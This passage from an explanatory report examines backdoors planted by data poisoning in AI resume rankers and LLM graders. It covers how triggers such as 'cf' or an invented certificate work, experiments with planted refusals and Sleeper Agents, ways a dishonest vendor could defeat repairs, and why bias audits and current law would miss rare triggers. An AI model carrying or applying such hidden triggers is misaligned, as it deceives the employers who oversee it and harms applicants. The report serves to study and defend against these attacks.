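These results apply to whoever trains the model or sets its weights. A job applicant, or a seller who only adds examples to the data, can't choose the random numbers or build in a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues say that data poisoning probably wouldn't meet their definition of undetectable. They base this on the success of spectral signatures, but that method has missed many poisoned examples in later tests.

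Kaneko gives a stronger argument about attacks that work only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training on those examples has to teach the ranker the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, so the attack fails if the rule is too complex to learn from examples. If the ranker can learn it, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

In one experiment, four language models had to learn a secret rule about sequences of 16 numbers from examples that included 10,000 triggers. When the rule depended on one position, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions, both accuracies stayed close to 50%, which is chance. Defenders also did about as well as attackers on three published attacks that use grammar, style or combinations of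 ordinary words as triggers.

To use the theorem, an employer would need labelled examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. A company with 50 resumes that it knew to be triggered could find the certificate by reading them. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the rule, so it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor can be detected or removed. It excludes attackers who design the text of their poisoned examples around a secret key.

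### Retraining and fine-tuning

The most reliable repair is to discard the ranker and train a new one from a clean starting model on records the company trusts. In the toy ranker, the certificate's weight then stays at zero. Removing only some of the poisoned examples before retraining is much less effective. If the company finds 45 of the 50, a weak candidate who names the certificate still has a 55% chance of an interview because of the remaining five. Missed examples like these may be why, in later tests of the spectral-signatures filter, the backdoor often still worked after retraining.

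Buyers often have too little data for full retraining, so they may fine-tune the supplied model on clean examples instead. Both ordinary updates of this kind and deliberate attempts at repair have had very uneven effects on backdoors. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned their most heavily poisoned grader on clean data. The share of the attacker's answers that got the top grade fell from 93.8% to 6.25%, but their average grade fell only from 4.9 to 2.79, well above the 1.51 they got before the attack. The grader's agreement with GPT-4o mini also fell, from 45% to 35%.

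Planted refusals were more persistent. Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes through the data, it still refused 19% to 27% of questions on each of the four targeted topics. The cricket examples had little to do with targeted topics such as lawyers or a political party, so examples from those topics might have worked better. But a company could only choose such examples if it knew which topics were targeted.

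*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a fine-tuning defense in which the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger. The unknown and known backdoors move close together in the model's internal representations, so the same training weakens both. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41% across several tests on language models. It is unclear whether this would work on a ranker that only produces scores.

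A dishonest vendor could make fine-tuning useless. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network, using one extra layer, so that its outputs stay the same but ordinary training never changes its weights. The company would at least notice that training had no effect. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, one attempted repair in the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments, training a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, made its backdoor harder to detect.

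### Pruning

Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to serve only the backdoor. In the toy ranker, the company could set the certificate's weight to zero without making its rankings worse. Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method, removes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, then fine-tunes what is left. The fine-tuning is necessary because an attacker who expects pruning can place the backdoor in neurons that ordinary inputs also use.

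Twenty honest resumes also use the weight that holds the planted preference for a small university, so setting it to zero would also erase anything real the ranker had learned about the university's graduates. In language models, results from *LLM Forensics* suggest that removing the neurons that respond most clearly to a trigger could leave the planted behaviour intact. Newer pruning methods are meant to identify the responsible neurons more precisely, but they don't seem to have been tested on resume rankers.

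### Merging two models

Merging combines two models that started from the same base model by averaging their weights:

merged weights = α × (weights of model A) + (1 − α) × (weights of model B)

Averaging the poisoned toy ranker with a clean one at α = 0.5 would halve the certificate's weight, but a weak candidate who names the certificate would still have a 54% chance of an interview. If both rankers had the same backdoor, averaging would not weaken it.

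Tong and colleagues merged a grader that scores single answers with one that picks the better of two. Both had backdoors triggered by "cf". Their attack success rate is the share of the attacker's answers that got the top grade or won the comparison.

| Task | What the attacker controlled | Attack success before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading one answer | Text only | 1.25% | 1.25% |
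| Grading one answer | Text and labels | 25% | 0% |
| Grading one answer | Everything | 93.8% | 0% |
| Comparing two answers | Text only | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| Comparing two answers | Text and labels | 25% | 12.5% |
| Comparing two answers | Everything | 95% | 58.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, merging cuts attack success to near zero, but this holds only for grading single answers. In that setting, the average grade in the strongest attack also fell from 4.9 to 1.62, close to its original level, and agreement with GPT-4o mini rose from 45% to 54%. When answers were compared in pairs, the attacker's answer still won 58.8% of the time in the strongest attack after merging, compared with 22.5% before any poisoning. An employer that ranks applicants by comparing them in pairs should not rely on the near-zero figure.

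It is also unclear why merging worked so well on two poisoned models. Tong and colleagues cite the explanation that averaging dilutes the backdoor, but this assumes that one of the models is clean. The two models had learned to respond to "cf" in different ways, one by giving a 5 and the other by choosing a winner, so the changes to their weights may have partly cancelled out. Earlier work had found merging useful against backdoors in other language tasks. There seems to be no later test on graders or resume rankers, and each figure in the table comes from only 80 answers.

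A repaired model's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the backdoor is gone. Tong and colleagues also tried putting five worked examples with explanations in the prompt. When the grader compared answers, this raised its accuracy on clean inputs from 54% to 85%, but the attacker's answer still won 93.8% of the time.

### What each check or repair needs

An employer that can use the ranker only through the vendor's website can change or delete resume details and compare scores, but it can't use the other methods on the vendor's model. If it has the model's weights, it can use more of them, though several also require data it may not have.

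| Check or repair | Weights | Data | Queries or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger search like Neural Cleanse | Yes | Some clean inputs | A long search, often too long for text |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes, for a model that writes text | A few ordinary questions | 510 generated texts, then tests of the candidates |
| Reading internal activity | Yes | Examples to train the detector | One run for each resume |
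| Classifying an adapter | Only the adapter's | A large set of clean and poisoned adapters | No queries, but the classifier needs training |
| Swapping details | No | Test resumes and a list of details to try | 30,000 scores for 300 universities and 100 resumes |
| Deleting lines | No | Resumes the ranker has placed near the top | About 800 scores per opening |
| Retraining | Only those of a clean starting model, if it uses one | Enough trusted records to train a ranker | A full training run |
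| Fine-tuning | Yes | Clean examples, ideally close to the unknown target | A shorter training run |
| Pruning | Yes | Clean examples | Runs to measure activity, usually followed by fine-tuning |
| Merging | Yes, for two models with the same base | None | None, apart from tests of the result |

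## Would a hiring audit or the law catch a poisoned ranker?

Some employers have to test their hiring software for discrimination. The usual test is a bias audit, which compares how often a system selects people from different groups. It can reveal a poisoned ranker only if the poisoning changes the results for one of those groups.

### How a bias audit works

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate:

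impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an invented example in which a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). The women's impact ratio is therefore 0.98.

The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. This is a rule of thumb, and according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

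At the logistics company, 3 of the 100 applicants over fifty (3%) and 17 of the 300 younger ones (5.7%) reached the recruiter. The ratio of those rates is 0.53, well below four-fifths. But a ranker that ignored age would send the recruiter three or fewer older applicants about one time in five, so the result from one opening is weak evidence of age bias. In addition, the federal guidelines cover only race, sex and ethnicity, and age discrimination falls under a separate law.

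### A trigger that few applicants have

Suppose 1 in 10,000 applicants lists the Corvane certificate, and an auditor examines 5,000 applications. The chance that none of them lists it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61

There is a 30% chance of exactly one such resume and a 9% chance of two or more. The auditor would need about 30,000 applications to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

One or two of these resumes would barely change the impact ratio. Suppose half the 5,000 applicants are women and the ranker selects 125 people of each sex. If two women with the certificate take the places of two men, the ranker selects 127 women and 123 men, and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.97. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only after 14 such swaps.

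The certificate seller's customers are much more common, at 40 in 4,000 applicants, so an audit would include some. In the earlier example, the planted preference gave them eight extra places out of 200. Even if men took all eight places from women, a ranker that would otherwise have selected 100 of each would select 108 men and 92 women, a ratio of 0.85, which still passes.

For tools that score applicants, New York's rules use a different measure, the scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the median. An auditor comparing scoring rates could completely miss an attack at a company that passes on only the top 5% of applicants. Mara's move from 180th place out of 400 to 6th doesn't change any group's scoring rate, because she was already in the top half. A poisoned ranker could also move every member of a group from the top 20 to around 150th without changing that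 group's scoring rate. An auditor would see that demotion by comparing selection rates, and could reasonably use them here because the ranker decides who goes forward.

### A poisoned university

The screener poisoned against Stanford graduates selected 73% of their resumes, but 98% of the same resumes when they named another university. The ratio is 0.74, below the four-fifths threshold. But the usual audit compares sexes and racial groups, not universities, so it would not include this ratio.

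The effect could still show up if the university stands in for a protected group, meaning that members of that group are much more likely than other applicants to have gone there. Women's colleges are the clearest example, and Amazon's abandoned model marked down graduates of two of them. A historically Black university could stand in for race, and a foreign university for national origin. Some other attributes, such as a language or membership of a women's sports club, could also stand in for a protected group.

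Even a perfect stand-in can pass the audit. Suppose a share s of female applicants went to a particular women's college, and the poisoned ranker selects them r times as often as it otherwise would. If it would otherwise treat men and women equally,

women's impact ratio = 1 − s(1 − r)

| Share of women who went to the college | Ratio if the effect matches the Stanford experiment | Ratio if the ranker rejects every graduate |
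|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 80% | Just under 0.80 | 0.20 |

If the effect were as strong as in the Stanford experiment, the ratio would fall below four-fifths only when more than three quarters of the women were graduates of the college.

A significance test would be more sensitive. If 10% of the women are graduates and the audit covers 2,500 applicants of each sex, the selection rates are 95.5% and 98%. That gap is about five standard errors, too large to be chance. The auditor would know something was wrong, but not whether an attacker or a skewed hiring history had caused it.

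### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bans employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The law applies to jobs based at an office in the city. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The law would probably cover the logistics company's ranker for a job at a New York City office, because the ranking alone determines who reaches the recruiter.

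An auditor could meet the minimum requirements with a spreadsheet that lists each applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and result. The auditor doesn't have to read a resume, see the training data or run the ranker. The deadline for the next audit depends on the date of the last one, so a company could audit a clean ranker, retrain it on poisoned records a week later and use it for most of a year before the next audit.

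Auditors normally use records of how the tool treated real applicants, but they can use test data if there are too few records. An invented certificate would almost certainly not appear in resumes written for a test. Auditors can also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though the employer must still publish the group's number of applicants and selection rate.

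*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide to the law, says the law doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad result. Other anti-discrimination laws may. The guide also says the law doesn't apply when an employer searches a resume bank or contacts people who haven't applied. That excludes both the 2020 resume-search attack and the 2024 attack that put chosen people on companies' shortlists.

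The city takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form large employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The EEOC voted 2-1 on 8 December 2026 to end that reporting, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (2026). The city may have to rewrite its definition, but auditors could keep using the same categories.

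### Federal law in the United States

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that has unequal effects, even if it didn't intend them. This is called disparate-impact liability, and it matters for poisoning because an employer usually doesn't know its ranker is poisoned.

The federal government is retreating from enforcing this kind of liability. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC has since approved a final rule withdrawing its guidelines on selection procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported a projected effective date of January 2027 and said other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. The June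 opinion leaves Title VII, private lawsuits and state-law claims unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

A 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would make a poisoned ranker harder to challenge. It argues that plaintiffs must show, from the pleading stage onwards, that the hiring practice itself caused the disparity, and that they must also identify an alternative that works equally well and has less unequal effects. Someone who knew about the poisoning could easily point to the same ranker trained without the poisoned examples, but a rejected applicant who didn't know would have a much weaker case. Such opinions guide federal agencies but don't bind the courts.

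Even the old guidelines offered little protection against poisoning. They let an employer justify adverse impact by showing that a selection method predicts job performance. A backdoored ranker could pass that test, because it works normally for nearly everyone. Agencies also usually ignored the separate stages of a hiring process if the process as a whole had no adverse impact.

### The EU AI Act and NIST's guidance

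Annex III of the European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attacks, with measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article also covers tampering with pretrained components, so a vendor would have to consider the language model underneath its ranker. For systems that continue to learn in use, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, as in the retraining loop that helped the certificate seller.

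These duties don't apply yet. An amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards are ready, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

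Those standards will matter a lot because Article 15 doesn't say which checks are enough. A vendor might filter its data for unusual text and log every change to its records and still miss the seller's customers, whose resumes and labels are genuine. The amendment should make bias audits easier in one respect, though. Orrick says it extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and an auditor can't compare racial groups without knowing who belongs to them.

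In the United States, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) offers guidance on poisoning and other attacks on machine learning, but NIST describes the guidance as voluntary. It is meant to inform later standards and practice guides. An employer could make it binding on a vendor by writing specific checks into the contract.

### Is the vendor or the employer responsible?

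No court seems to have ruled on a poisoned ranker, so the answer has to come from more general rules. New York makes the employer responsible for ensuring that an audit took place, even if the vendor arranged it. That rule doesn't settle who must pay for harm that the audit misses.

In its guidance *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC told employers that they could often be liable for an AI selection tool that a vendor had designed. The agency has since taken the guidance down, but the underlying law hasn't changed. Vendors may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that applicants could sue Workday, a software company, as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The ruling let the case continue but didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

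The EU Act is clearer about who must guard against poisoning. Article 15 applies mainly to the provider, which is usually the vendor. An employer that buys the system must follow the instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the system. If the logistics company trains a ranker for its own use, it is the provider and has both sets of duties. A company that substantially modifies a purchased ranker can also become its provider, but it isn't obvious how much fine-tuning counts as substantial.

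### What an audit for poisoning would add

An audit designed to find poisoning would need the ranker and its training records as well as the results. The training records are a much better place to look for a rare trigger. If 50 of the 10,000 files list the Corvane certificate, a random sample of 500 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them, although the auditor would still have to notice the certificate. Counting words across all 10,000 files would be better still.

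The auditor could also compare more attributes, including universities, former employers and staffing agencies. Applying the four-fifths rule to each would produce many false alarms. With an overall selection rate of 5%, a university with 20 applicants has about a 36% chance of having none selected, even if the ranker treats its graduates fairly. Swapping university names on identical resumes avoids this problem.

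For triggers that raise a score, the auditor should concentrate on the resumes the ranker selected. If the certificate gets a resume selected 90% of the time and the ranker selects 5% of all applicants, certificate holders are 18 times as common among the selected resumes as among all applications. The logistics company selects only 200 resumes a year, so the auditor could run the deletion test on all of them, removing one line at a time. For triggers that lower a score, the auditor should start with strong applicants whom the ranker rejected.

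The company would have to repeat these tests whenever it retrained the ranker or the vendor replaced the underlying model. It should also record a hash of the version the auditor tested, so it can confirm that the file in use is the same one.
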